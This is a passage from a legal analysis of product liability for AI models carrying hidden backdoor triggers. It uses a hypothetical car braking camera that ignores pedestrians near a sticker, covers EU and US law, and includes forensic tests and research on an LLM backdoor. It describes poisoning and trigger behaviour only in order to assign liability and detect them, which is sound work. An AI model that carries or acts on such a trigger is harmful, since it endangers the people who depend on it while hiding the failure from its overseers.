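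The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A product is placed on the market when a business first supplies it in the EU. The original text had "after 9 December 2026", while the 1985 directive continued to cover products placed on the market before that date, so neither directive covered products placed on the market on 9 December. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May.

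A car that reached the market in 2025 therefore stays under the 1985 directive even if it hits someone in 2028. For the braking camera, this may make little difference to the finding of defect, since the older law also defines a defect by the safety people are entitled to expect, and the car is a physical product in any case. The choice of directive matters more when a company sells a model on its own. A major update might also bring an old car under the new rules, though a routine patch would not. Recital 40 treats a substantially modified product as one made available at the time of the modification, so a pedestrian could argue that an update which added a new kind of automatic braking, with new hazards, had created a new product.

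### The American categories

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. Judges often draw on the Restatements, treatises that summarise the law but don't bind any court. Under the Third Restatement, a product is defective if, when it is sold or distributed, it has a manufacturing defect, a defective design, or inadequate instructions or warnings (*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, 2025).

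A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design. Justia's *Manufacturing Defects Supporting Products Liability Legal Claims* includes the example of a contaminated bottle of cough syrup. The maker is liable for the harm the syrup causes, no matter how carefully it chose the ingredients and supervised the factory.

A product has a design defect when the design itself is too dangerous. Sharkey (2024) reports in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that most courts now use some form of risk-utility test, which weighs a design's benefits against its dangers. The Third Restatement also requires the victim to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have kept the benefits and reduced the danger, but courts have not widely adopted this stricter version. Under the older consumer-expectations test, from the Second Restatement of 1965, a product is defective if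 it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test is closer to the European one.

A maker fails to warn when it does not tell users about a danger that was not obvious and that it should have told them about. Courts judge this by what was reasonable. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how "strict" liability for designs and warnings, but not for manufacturing defects, has in this way drifted towards negligence, the ordinary law of carelessness.

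A claim about warnings would be weak for the pedestrian. A supplier that did not know about the sticker could hardly have warned of it. Because the pedestrian would never have read the car's manual, he would also have to show that a warning would have changed what the driver did. The duty to warn becomes more useful after someone discovers the trigger, because the Third Restatement also requires a seller, in some circumstances, to warn customers after the sale if it knows, or reasonably should know, of a substantial risk. Sharkey stresses that companies cannot test an AI product once and then ignore the risks that appear in use.

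### Departure from the design, or part of it

The pedestrian would want the court to find a manufacturing defect, because he would then not have to show that anyone could have built a safer camera at a reasonable cost. The car maker would rather argue about the design. Courts have not had to decide this question for a backdoor, because nobody has publicly traced an injury to one. The law firm McCarter & English notes that even ordinary design defects are often hard to tell from manufacturing defects.

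Whether a hidden trigger is a manufacturing defect depends largely on what a court takes the "design" of a trained model to be. If the design is the finished file of weights, no camera departs from it, because each contains a perfect copy, trigger included. This reading would suit the car maker, but it would mean that a model could have a manufacturing defect only if the copying went wrong. It would also treat the trigger as part of the company's plan, even though nobody at the company wanted it or knew about it.

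The design could instead be defined as the camera's purpose, which is to make the car brake for pedestrians. On this view the trigger is clearly a departure from the design, but so is every other failure to brake for a pedestrian. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, objects to that result. An airbag's designers specify the physical conditions under which it should inflate, so an airbag that stays shut outside those conditions has not malfunctioned, even if a passenger is hurt. Developers of AI safety functions tend to specify an outcome instead, such as "do not crash". If a malfunction is any departure from the maker's evident intention, every crash is a malfunction, however good the system is. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" because it penalises companies for adding safety functions that prevent most accidents but not all.

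He would return to the Second Restatement and ask whether the system performed more dangerously than consumers would expect, given adequate warning of its inherent dangers. This test would protect a supplier whose camera occasionally misses someone in heavy rain, but probably not the supplier in the sticker case. A warning that the system may miss pedestrians in poor visibility would not lead consumers to expect it to fail in good light because of a decoration on a van.

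A third possible meaning of "design", and the most convincing for a planted trigger, is the supplier's specification for building the model, which covers the published model to start from, the kind of images to use, the training code and the required behaviour. If an attacker slips altered images into the dataset, the supplier has trained the model on data that doesn't match the specification. On this reading the trigger is a manufacturing defect, like contamination in a batch of medicine. A missed detection in heavy rain usually is not, because the supplier followed the specification and the failure comes from the specification's limits.

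A manufacturing defect usually affects a few items and a design defect affects them all, but the number of affected items is a poor test of which kind of defect a product has. If contamination spoiled a drug company's entire output of syrup, nobody would infer that the company had designed the syrup to be poisonous. The car maker could object that every one of its cars contains the trigger, but that is weak evidence of a design defect for the same reason.

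A more serious objection is that a specification can be vague. The pedestrian can show a departure more easily if the supplier wrote down exactly which data it would use. But a supplier that downloaded a popular model and trained it until the scores looked good leaves him almost nothing to compare the product with, and could end up better off for having been careless. Courts could avoid this by assuming that every supplier intends at least a model free of outside tampering. It would also be easier for the pedestrian to argue that the careless supplier's design was defective.

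The argument for treating the trigger as a design defect starts from the supplier's own choices to build on a stranger's model, buy images without checking their source and let one camera control the brake. RAND's *Hacked Autonomous Vehicles* takes this approach to cyberattacks on self-driving cars. It predicts that courts will weigh how foreseeable a specific attack was against the cost of less vulnerable technology, under both strict liability and negligence.

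Under a risk-utility test, the pedestrian could argue that a hidden trigger has no benefit and that the same camera without it would be safer. The supplier would answer that the pedestrian must identify something it could have done to produce such a camera. The weakness of current detectors would then be a reason to reject his claim. He would do better to propose a design that stays safe even if the model has a backdoor, such as one with a radar sensor that can apply the brake independently.

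Whether a radar sensor is worth its price depends on which benefits the court counts. Suppose the sensor costs $40 a car, or $40 million for a million cars, and the model has a 0.2 per cent chance of containing a backdoor that would cause $100 million in harm. The expected harm is 0.002 × $100 million, or $200,000, so backdoors alone would not justify the sensor. But radar would also detect pedestrians whom a clean camera misses in the dark, and the court should count those savings too. Some other precautions cost so little that this calculation hardly matters. For example, checking that a downloaded file is identical to the publisher's original would stop an attacker who had swapped in an altered copy, although it would not help if the original was already poisoned.

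The better classification depends on how the trigger got there:

| Origin of the trigger | Better classification | Main argument on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider poisons the training images | Manufacturing defect | The supplier chose to rely on unchecked data |
| An attacker swaps in an altered copy of a published model | Manufacturing defect | Every camera contains the model the supplier installed |
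| An employee plants the rule against instructions | Manufacturing defect | The employee's work was part of the company's own design process |
| The company orders the hidden rule itself | Design defect | The rule may breach the specification the company gave its customer |
| The model learns a natural trojan from its data | Design defect | The vendor may have failed to deliver the variety of images that the supplier ordered |

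An American victim thus has a harder case to prove when the trigger is a natural trojan than when someone planted it, even if the injury is the same. The victim would have to show that better data or a different design was feasible, or rely on consumer expectations in a state that allows that argument. In Europe, the victim could argue in both cases that the car lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect.

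### How American courts treat software and AI

These categories apply only to products, and American courts have long hesitated to treat software as one. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) concludes that whether software counts as a product would probably not be a problem when it is part of a physical system. The pedestrian's claim concerns a car, which has been a standard example of a product since the Second Restatement. He need not have bought the car, because Florida and other states extend strict liability to bystanders whose injury was foreseeable.

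Apps and online services are the hardest to classify as products. In 2023 a federal court in California, handling hundreds of claims that social media had harmed young people, assessed each allegedly defective function separately and declined to decide whether a whole platform was a product. It asked whether each function was more like tangible property or more like ideas and expression. The law blog Drug & Device Law (2025) reports that another court used a similar method for Uber's ride-hailing app in 2024 and found some of its safety features enough like products for strict liability claims to proceed. A California state court, by contrast, found in 2023 that Facebook was more like a service.

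The best-known AI case so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to the company's chatbots, died by suicide. She complained about what the chatbots wrote and about the app's lack of age checks and of any way to report problems. The company argued that it provided a service rather than a product. The judge ruled that the app was a product for claims that arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. She drew on an earlier Florida decision that also treated an app as a product, in a case where a Lyft driver hit someone and the victim claimed that the design of the driver's app had distracted the driver.

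The *Garcia* ruling has limits as a precedent because the judge was deciding only whether the case could go ahead and had to accept the mother's allegations as true. Nobody had yet proved a defect. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, suggests that such early victories may give plaintiffs false hope. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, see a wider shift in which courts ask whether a feature works like a traditional component, safety mechanism or control system, but they caution that courts have not definitively classified AI as a product.

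A model that decides when to brake is clearly a control system, and its output is a command to a machine. Product law would be harder to apply to a hidden trigger in a chatbot that gives medical advice, because the harm would come through words. The victim could follow the *Garcia* approach and challenge the concealed rule instead of the advice, but the company would probably reply that the rule caused harm only by changing what the chatbot said.

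Custom software may also not count as a product. Sharkey notes that the Third Restatement suggests treating mass-market software as a good and made-to-order software as a service. If the camera supplier fine-tuned its model for a single car maker, that sounds like a service. But the car maker then sold the model in a million identical cars, and mass production is one of the main reasons for strict liability.

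### Triggers that arrive after the sale

The camera may have had no backdoor when the car left the factory, then received one in an update two years later. A European manufacturer can ordinarily escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale. Article 11 removes this defence where the defect comes from software, including updates, within the manufacturer's control. The European Parliament and Council define that control to include updates that another company supplies with the manufacturer's authorisation. The car maker could therefore be liable for a poisoned update from the camera supplier.

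If an attacker breaks into cars and replaces their models himself, nobody has authorised that software. The pedestrian would instead have to base his claim on the weakness that let the attacker in, or on the car maker's failure to supply a security update that would have fixed it. The second argument would fail if the maker had offered the update and the owner had ignored it.

American law is less settled here because, under the Third Restatement, defectiveness depends on the product's condition at the time of sale or distribution. A court could treat the update as a new distribution, or as a product itself. If it did neither, the pedestrian would probably have to rely on negligence or a duty to warn after the sale.

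### Triggers that have never fired

Researchers might discover the trigger before anyone is hurt, when a million owners have cars that brake normally and may do so for years. Those cars can already be defective, because the European test concerns the product's safety, the American definition concerns its condition when sold, and neither requires an accident. But the owners will have difficulty showing a loss that can be compensated under the law.

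Europe's main precedent involves heart implants. Boston Scientific had found that some of its pacemakers might lose battery power too early, and that a switch in some of its defibrillators might fail. Patients had the devices replaced, and German health insurers sued for the cost, although nobody had shown that the particular devices removed were faulty. The Court of Justice of the European Union announced in *Where a medical device has a potential defect* (2015) that when devices of one model have a potential defect, a court may classify all of them as defective, and that the manufacturer must pay for replacement where this is necessary to restore the expected level of safety.

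Noerr's *Federal Court of Justice (also) rules on product liability for medical devices* (2015) reports that the pacemakers were 17 to 20 times more likely to fail than normal, but that only four of 46,000 defibrillators had failed, or about one in 11,500. The court accepted that a small risk to each patient could be enough for a defect, because a failure could kill and the patients depended on the devices. A low chance of activation would therefore not by itself prevent a product with a hidden trigger from counting as defective.

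Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Melnitchouk, Pearl and McAdams (2015) read it as limited to life-sustaining medical devices, but recognised that national courts might extend it. Noerr points out that the German court had asked only about implants. Bergkamp (2015), in *Is There a Defect in the European Court's Defect Test?*, criticised the judges for painting "with a broad brush" and avoiding the difficult issues. Recital 30 of the new directive takes up the ruling's idea. It would allow a court to find a product defective without establishing its actual defect if another product from the same production series has already been proven defective. The recital gives life-sustaining devices as an example of products with an especially high risk, so other products may also qualify. An emergency brake is a plausible candidate because its failure can kill, although a driver, unlike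 a heart patient, has a fallback and can still brake manually.

The car owners may not need this argument. Nobody knew which pacemakers had the flaw, but anyone who can compare the cameras' model files can establish that two cars contain the same rule. The uncertainty is whether a driver will ever encounter the sticker. Recital 30 would help mainly where cars contain different versions of the model and engineers have tested only some of them.

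A defect alone does not entitle a product's owner to compensation. The insurers could recover their costs because the Court treated necessary replacement surgery as damage from personal injury. Hunton & Williams (2015) note that the manufacturer had recommended only switching off the faulty part of the defibrillators, so the Court left it to the German judges to decide whether surgery was necessary. Replacing a car's camera injures nobody, and the directive excludes damage to the defective product itself. A car owner who wants a new camera or part of the price back would have to rely on the sales contract or consumer law.

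In *Cahen v. Toyota Motor Corp* (2017), American car owners made a similar claim about ordinary hacking risks. They argued that poor computer security had put them in danger and made their cars worth less than they had paid, but they could not name a vehicle hacked outside a controlled setting. The Ninth Circuit called the danger speculative and held that the owners lacked standing, meaning they had not shown the concrete injury that federal courts require to hear a case. It also rejected the overpayment claim because they had offered no supporting facts, such as recalls, falling resale values or money spent on replacements. The decision is unpublished and does not bind later courts.

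The owners of certain Chrysler vehicles had stronger facts. In 2015 researchers hacked a Jeep Cherokee while a journalist was driving it, and the manufacturer recalled the affected vehicles and issued a free software fix. A trial judge at first allowed a claim for lost value to proceed, and the US Supreme Court declined to intervene in January 2019 (Washington Legal Foundation, 2019). But even after the parties had exchanged evidence, the owners offered no evidence that they had overpaid, and the Seventh Circuit, another federal appeal court, upheld the dismissal (Justia, *Flynn v. FCA US LLC*, 2022).

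A dormant backdoor would give owners a better argument than the one in *Cahen*, which relied on the risk that a hacker might one day find a way in. Here someone has already tampered with the model, and an engineer could demonstrate the result with a sticker and a dummy. But the Jeep case shows that owners also need proof of a financial loss, even when the flaw is real and widely reported. Owners of the braking-camera car would need evidence such as a fall in resale prices after the discovery, or receipts for a replacement system. A prompt free repair would make either harder to produce.

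## Proving that a hidden trigger caused the harm

The injured pedestrian is better placed than those car owners, since any court recognises a broken leg as a loss. But his case has so far depended on luck, because the car happened to keep its images and engineers happened to notice the sticker. If the car had overwritten the images and the van had driven away, he would know only that the car did not brake.

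### What he must prove

Article 10 of the European Union's directive *Liability for defective products* (2024) requires a claimant to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. National law sets the standard of proof, which is often a high degree of probability.

Medical records will prove the damage. To investigate the rest, engineers would normally reconstruct the accident by taking an identical car to the same street and putting a dummy where the pedestrian stood. Nobody knows to bring the sticker, so the car brakes every time. The pedestrian is then worse off than without the test, because the car maker can now say that the camera works, and other explanations become more credible, such as low sun or a driver who cancelled the automatic braking by pressing the accelerator.

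Even if he finds the sticker, he has to show that a clean camera would have helped him. Say the car was travelling at 50 km/h, a clean camera needs 0.3 seconds to react, and the brakes then slow the car by 9 metres per second every second. The car needs about 15 metres to stop, so a clean camera would have prevented the collision if he stepped out 20 metres ahead. If he stepped out 10 metres ahead, it would only have cut the impact speed to about 34 km/h, and the parties would argue over how much worse the faster impact made his injuries.

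But he does not have to prove that the model contains a backdoor. Under the European test, he can argue that the car failed to detect a plainly visible man in daylight, without explaining why. Identifying the trigger would make his evidence much stronger, but it is not legally required.

### Getting evidence from the companies

The companies hold most of the useful evidence. Article 9 requires a defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it holds once the claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible. A police report and a witness who saw the car drive into the claimant without slowing should be enough, because plausibility is a lower standard than proof.

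The pedestrian could ask for any stored images, the model that was running that day, its update history and reports of similar accidents. The defendant may have to compile new documents from information it holds, and the court can order it to present technical evidence in an understandable form. But a car maker that does not know about the trigger cannot explain it, and a judge can learn nothing from reading the model's weights. The pedestrian therefore mainly needs permission for his own expert to run the model.

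The car maker will probably object that the weights are a trade secret, but that alone does not defeat the request. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can restrict who sees the files or attends the hearing. The car maker can also ask for evidence from the claimant, such as phone records that might show he was looking at a screen when he stepped out.

Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, and the car maker may never have received the weights of the model inside a sealed camera it bought. The directive leaves disclosure by third parties and disclosure before a lawsuit to national law. The pedestrian therefore has a reason to sue the camera supplier as well.

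### What the court may presume

Article 10 also contains five presumptions. Each requires the court to accept that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, once the claimant has shown something easier to prove. The defendant can rebut any of them with contrary evidence.

If a defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. This helps the pedestrian if the supplier refuses to hand over the model. It probably doesn't help if the car overwrote its images in the normal way a minute after the crash, because the company has no images to disclose. A defendant could rebut the presumption with other evidence that the car was safe.

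A court must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. According to recital 46, this includes a product without a legally required means of logging its operation. A missing recorder could therefore help the pedestrian's case even though he cannot say what it would have recorded. The car maker could argue that the rule had another purpose, or that the car was safe despite the breach.

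An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use has the same effect. The directive's example is an exploding glass bottle, and the recital describes cases where the defect is undisputed. A car that fails to brake for one pedestrian is less clear. The car maker would argue that every automatic braking system occasionally misses people, and the pedestrian might need video of the scene to show that this miss was different.

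Once the injured pedestrian has established a defect, the court must presume causation if the harm is typical of that defect. Under Recital 47, courts should judge this mainly from similar cases. There are no known injuries from backdoored models, but there are many from cars that failed to brake, and a court could reasonably use those. The car maker would then have to prove, for instance, that the trigger sticker was facing away from the camera or that the man stepped out too late for any brake to help.

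The last presumption is the most useful to the claimant. If he still faces excessive difficulty after disclosure, in particular because the case is technically complex, he need only show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. Under Recital 48, machine learning is a source of such complexity, and he need not explain how the AI system works or prove that the difficulty exists. He still needs some evidence, because if he has only the missed detection, the car maker can argue that the sun or the driver was an equally likely cause. An expert's finding that the model ignores pedestrians near a certain sticker would probably meet the lower standard, even without an image proving that the sticker was there.

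The car maker could rebut this presumption by replaying the stored images through the model and showing that it detects the man, or by producing data showing that the driver overrode the brake. Weaker evidence should not be enough. Cars could drive millions of kilometres without a similar accident even if the model had a rare trigger, and a detector that often misses backdoors could miss this one too.

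Victims get none of these presumptions if the car was already on the market before the new directive applies. They must prove damage, defect and causation under the 1985 directive. The Court of Justice softened this requirement in a 2017 case about a hepatitis B vaccine made by Sanofi Pasteur. It ruled that national courts may rely on serious, specific and consistent circumstantial evidence, but may not automatically presume a defect from a fixed list of facts.

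### When an American jury may infer a defect

American courts often use an older rule, often called the malfunction doctrine, when a plaintiff cannot prove a specific defect. Section 3 of the Third Restatement allows a jury to infer a defect without identifying it if the incident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a product defect and was not caused solely by something other than a defect present at the time of sale. New brakes that fail on a dry road are a typical case. The inference is harder to draw if the product is old or others have repaired it.

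The jury may draw this inference, whereas a European court must apply a presumption once its conditions are met. For the pedestrian, the first condition is the main obstacle. Emergency brakes are meant to reduce accidents but cannot prevent all of them, so a missed detection does not ordinarily imply a defect the way a failed brake pedal does. His lawyer would have to describe the incident more narrowly, as a failure to detect an unobstructed adult in good light, and find an expert to testify that a sound system does not fail like that.

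In an American lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other before trial and can subpoena companies that nobody has sued. A plaintiff could therefore obtain the supplier's model weights even without suing the supplier.

*Bookout v. Toyota* (2013), in an Oklahoma state court, shows how much a plaintiff can achieve with circumstantial evidence in a software case. In 2007 Jean Bookout was leaving a highway in a 2005 Camry when, she said, the car would not slow down. She pulled the parking brake, and the car left a long skid mark before it crashed. She was badly injured and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal. NASA engineers working for the US road safety regulator had reported in 2011 that they found no electronic cause for such accidents in Toyota cars.

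Bookout's lawyers relied on experts who had studied Toyota's source code in a secure room. Michael Barr, a software engineer, testified that corruption of a single bit of memory could stop a task that helped control the throttle, and that the car's safety checks might not detect the failure. In tests on other cars, deliberately stopping the task left the throttle open. Nobody could show that this had happened in Bookout's car, because restarting the engine would have erased the evidence. The jury still found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million in compensation. The parties settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages.

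A jury's verdict sets no precedent, and Bookout had advantages that the pedestrian lacks. The skid mark supported her account that she was trying to stop. Her experts could also read the program line by line and point to a weak safety check, whereas a trained model has no line of code about stickers. But a backdoor stays in the model's weights, unlike a corrupted bit, which disappears, so investigators who have the right model and the right images can reproduce the failure.

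### What investigators need

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images from the seconds before impact | Whether the man and the sticker were in view | The car overwrites them, or compression removes detail |
| Exact model and software version | Which model was controlling the brake | An update replaces it |
| Weights in a form that an expert can run | Whether the same images cause the same failure | The supplier keeps no archive, or nobody can compel it to share |
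| Speed, braking and pedal data | Whether the driver or the timing explains the collision | The recorder does not save a minor impact |
| Provenance record | Where the trigger entered the supply chain | The companies never made one |

With the first three, an expert can work through the accident at a desk:

1. Copy the model from the car before any update, and compare its digital fingerprint with the supplier's archived versions. A change to any part of the file gives a different fingerprint.
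2. Run the stored images through the model on the same type of chip as the camera uses. If the model misses the man again, the expert has reproduced the failure.
3. Cover one part of the picture at a time. If the model detects the man only when the sticker is covered, the sticker is the likely trigger.
4. Add the sticker to unrelated scenes, and add other stickers of similar size and colour as a control.
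5. Repeat the test with a real car and a dummy, using the sticker in half the runs and choosing the order at random.

Suppose the car brakes in all 20 runs without the sticker and fails to brake in all 20 runs with it. If the sticker made no difference, the chance of the 20 failures falling in exactly those runs would be about 1 in 138 billion. That would prove that the sticker causes the failure, but the pedestrian would still need an image or a witness to show that the sticker was in the car's view at the time of the accident.

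These tests do not distinguish a planted trigger from a natural trojan or an adversarial sticker. Comparing the camera's model with the published model it was built from can help. If only the camera's model fails, fine-tuning or a later change probably introduced the fault, possibly by accident.

If the car kept no images, footage from a shop or another car's dashcam may show the van. Trigger inversion might also reconstruct the pattern from the model's weights. That would be evidence that the model is dangerous, but not that the pattern was on the street that day.

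### What the law requires products to record

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to automatically record, throughout their lifetime, events relevant to identifying risks, monitoring the system after sale and checking how it operates. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, where the log must include the input data that led to a match. Other systems need not keep every input. A log might therefore contain the same entry, that a camera found no pedestrian, whether the street was empty or the system missed someone.

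Companies must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. The new liability directive gives an injured person three years to sue from the time they know, or should know, of the damage, the defect and who is liable. A company could lawfully delete a log long before the person sues, so the person's lawyer should ask the company straight away to preserve it.

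Article 12 does not apply directly to the braking camera because the AI Act leaves cars mainly to vehicle legislation. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it adopts new technical rules under that legislation. Article 12 would apply directly to, for example, a high-risk safety component that helps to manage road traffic.

Since July 2024, all new cars sold in the EU must have an event data recorder, which stores data such as speed, braking and the state of safety systems for a few seconds around a collision. The data could show that the car never braked and that the driver did not press the accelerator. It does not include camera images, so it cannot show the sticker.

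The recorder may also save nothing when a car hits a pedestrian. Under the UN technical rules, it must save data when the car's speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or when certain safety devices fire. A 1,500 kg car that hits a 75 kg person at 50 km/h loses only about 2.4 km/h from the impact itself. The rules may therefore not require the recorder to save data unless a safety device fires, such as a bonnet that pops up to protect pedestrians. Lawmakers designed the European recorder for accident research by national authorities, so the pedestrian's access to its data would depend on national law.

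### Finding the trigger inside the model

Researchers have begun to trace how triggers work inside models, which could one day give courts a more direct explanation. The most thoroughly mapped example is the 8-billion-parameter model in *LLM Forensics*, which switches from English to French. Earlier work had found that the model's first layers combine the trigger words into a single signal, the middle layers carry that signal in a form that ordinary language probes miss, and the last layer turns it into French words. The backdoor reuses the model's normal mechanisms for French, so there is no separate circuit that an expert could point to.

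In the researchers' best runs, switching off selected internal features reduced the rate of French answers to triggered prompts by 79 percentage points, and switching on one feature produced French answers to 89 per cent of prompts without a trigger. An expert could use a similar pair of tests to show that a mechanism causes the behaviour rather than merely accompanying it.

Among features learned from the model's usual training mix, the most effective one produced German in only 7 per cent of prompts when switched on, compared with 95 per cent for French. The German trigger was known to exist because the model's developers had planted it. If a defendant's expert searches a model and finds no such mechanism, the failed search is therefore weak evidence that none exists. The method also requires the model's weights and a known trigger, and the study covered only language models.

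An accident may give investigators examples of the trigger to start from. Kaneko proves that a defender with enough labelled examples can reconstruct certain poisoned rules, and notes that in practice trigger examples come from deliberate attack tests or from analysis after an incident. Manufacturers could gather more of them by pooling images from similar accidents.

### The Newag trains

Outside analysts have already reported hidden conditions in a safety-relevant product, though in conventional software. In 2022 the Polish repair company SPS could not restart several Impuls trains it was servicing for the regional operator Koleje Dolnośląskie. The trains' manufacturer, Newag, blamed the servicing. SPS hired three members of Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers, to find out what was wrong.

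iFixit's *Polish Train Maker Is Suing the Hackers Who Exposed Its Anti-Repair Tricks* recounts how a chance comparison gave the analysts a clue. Two more trains that were waiting to go to SPS, and had never been near its workshop, stopped working with the same symptoms. Newag repaired them without revealing what it had done. The analysts then examined these trains and reported that a lock that had disabled trains after ten days standing still now took effect after 21 days, and that the software also checked the train's GPS position against known workshops.

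Woźniak (2024), in *Newag admits*, describes a train that locks on 21 November and 21 December each year and unlocks at the start of the following month. The November date matched maintenance planned at an independent yard in 2021. He adds that Poland's computer emergency response team considered the findings trustworthy. According to EDRi's *Chaos Computer Club supports hackers facing legal battle with railway manufacturer*, trains also shut down if they detected unregistered repairs.

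Newag denies all this. In *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* (2025) ("Is the Polish railway safe?"), it says that it never added functions to make trains fail or to stop competitors from servicing them. It blames unauthorised interference for anomalies in the control system, and says it had no motive because maintenance makes up only about 5 per cent of its business. But Woźniak reports that Newag stated in its copyright claim that the analysts had installed no modified software. They had restarted trains by changing stored settings, without altering the program. That makes it hard to blame the analysts for the locks, although it does not establish who wrote them.

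Newag sued SPS and the analysts in Warsaw, where the first hearing took place in August 2024, and brought another case in Gdańsk. In July 2025 iFixit put the two claims at 6.45 million and 5.1 million złoty, a total of over $3 million, and reported that three more trains had locked the month before. Krechetov and Savenkova report in *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* that SPS was preparing a counterclaim and that competition authorities and prosecutors had taken up the case. Newag says the competition authority declined to open proceedings in 2022 and called the matter a civil dispute. Gizmodo later reported that the same authority was investigating the company.

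The analysts could find dates and coordinates in the trains' software, but the pedestrian's expert could not find a trigger that way in a trained model. The expert could also face legal objections like those raised against the analysts. The Court of Justice has ruled that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program, or turn it back into readable code, to correct errors. Newag argues that neither the operator nor SPS had a licence for the control software, and that changing a stored setting did not correct an error. The pedestrian never bought the car, so he could not claim a purchaser's right. His expert should therefore get a disclosure order before opening the camera's software.

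## Which companies in the supply chain must pay

If the expert gets the disclosure order and the court finds that a defect in the car caused the pedestrian's injuries, the pedestrian still cannot collect from the person who planted the trigger, because nobody knows who that is. He needs a liable company that he can find and that has money. Article 8 of the EU directive lists the companies he can claim from, and usually there will be more than one.

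### From the car maker to the dealer

The car maker is the easiest to sue. It is liable as the car's manufacturer, including for damage from any defective component that it fitted or allowed someone else to fit. It is liable even if the camera arrived sealed and the car maker could not examine the model. A company that only puts its badge on a car built by someone else is also liable, because Article 4 defines "manufacturer" to include anyone who presents themselves as one.

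The camera supplier is liable alongside the car maker because its component made the car defective. Under Article 11, a component maker escapes liability if it proves that the defect is attributable to the finished product's design or to the product manufacturer's instructions. The supplier could try this defence if the car maker had ordered it to build on a particular published model that already contained the trigger, but not if the car maker had only asked for a camera that detects pedestrians.

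A company that sold the supplier a pre-trained model could be liable too, because a component can be intangible. Bertuzzi (2024), in *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU*, concludes that if a car whose driving system uses a commercial AI model hit someone, a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic would be liable alongside the car maker. The developer might reply that a model's output is only information, citing the *Krone* case, in which the Court of Justice refused to apply product liability to harmful advice in a newspaper. But the European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) limits the comparison to information that a system merely displays, which does not include a camera's report that the road is empty, because the camera produces that report itself.

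The data vendor is harder to hold liable under the directive. The definition of a component includes raw materials, and training images are in a sense the raw material of a model. But a component must also be integrated into the product or connected with it, and the images are not in the camera when it ships. The pedestrian would probably have to sue the vendor for negligence under national law.

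If the car maker is based outside the EU, the importer is liable for the full damage, as is any authorised representative, a company in the EU that the manufacturer has appointed in writing to act for it. If neither exists, the pedestrian can claim from a fulfilment service provider, which stores, packs or dispatches goods for others. These rules work better for physical goods than for downloads. When a European camera supplier downloads a model from a server on another continent, no company stores or ships it, and there is often no separate importer. The pedestrian loses little, since he can sue the camera supplier, but the supplier may have nobody in Europe to share the compensation with.

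The dealer who sold the car is a distributor and will rarely have to pay. A distributor is liable only if the victim cannot identify a liable company in the EU and the distributor, when asked, fails to name either such a company or its own supplier within a month. This is unlikely with a well-known make of car, but it could happen with an unbranded collision-warning camera bought online. The same rule applies to some online marketplaces that sell to consumers.

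If the car was a taxi, the directive would not make its operator liable merely for using it, because the operator provides a service, as the European Law Institute explains. National traffic law may still make the operator's motor insurer pay first, and Article 5 allows the insurer to take over the pedestrian's claim against the manufacturers.

### When fine-tuning makes a company the manufacturer

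Under Article 8, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. The camera supplier fine-tuned a published model, but it would be a manufacturer anyway because it makes the camera. The rule matters more for a company that only fine-tunes models, such as a workshop that retrains the models in a customer's delivery vans to recognise cyclists better.

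A court deciding whether a modification is substantial looks first at product safety law. If that law sets no threshold, the directive sets two conditions. The modification must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or increase the risk.

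Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue that for AI the relevant safety law is the AI Act. A company whose changes made it the new provider of a system under that Act would then automatically be a manufacturer under the directive, if it also supplied the modified system. Companies would not have to apply two definitions, but the AI Act's definition is hard to apply. It depends on whether the provider foresaw the change in its initial conformity assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that general-purpose systems usually have no such assessment to compare changes against. Where there is one, the provider can influence the outcome by describing future changes broadly at the start. CERRE treats even routine retraining on fresh data of the same type as a borderline case. Official guidelines were still pending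 in June 2026.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* instead sets a numerical threshold. A company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on the AI Act's duties for model providers only if it uses more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original. The workshop would use a tiny fraction of that. But this threshold concerns regulatory duties and would be a poor guide to who made a product dangerous, because a few hundred poisoned examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, and training on them takes very little computing power.

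Hacker and Holweg accept the one-third figure as a starting point but would also assess the likely consequences of the change. Minor fine-tuning would normally not count as a substantial modification, but even a short training run on biased or risky data would. Under this approach, a workshop that unknowingly trained on poisoned images has probably modified the vans substantially, because the hidden trigger is a new, unforeseen hazard. The workshop would then be liable as a manufacturer, even though it believed it was making a small improvement. The modification would also restart the directive's ten-year limit on claims. If the vans went on sale in 2027 and the workshop retrained the models in 2032, victims could sue over the modified vans until 2042.

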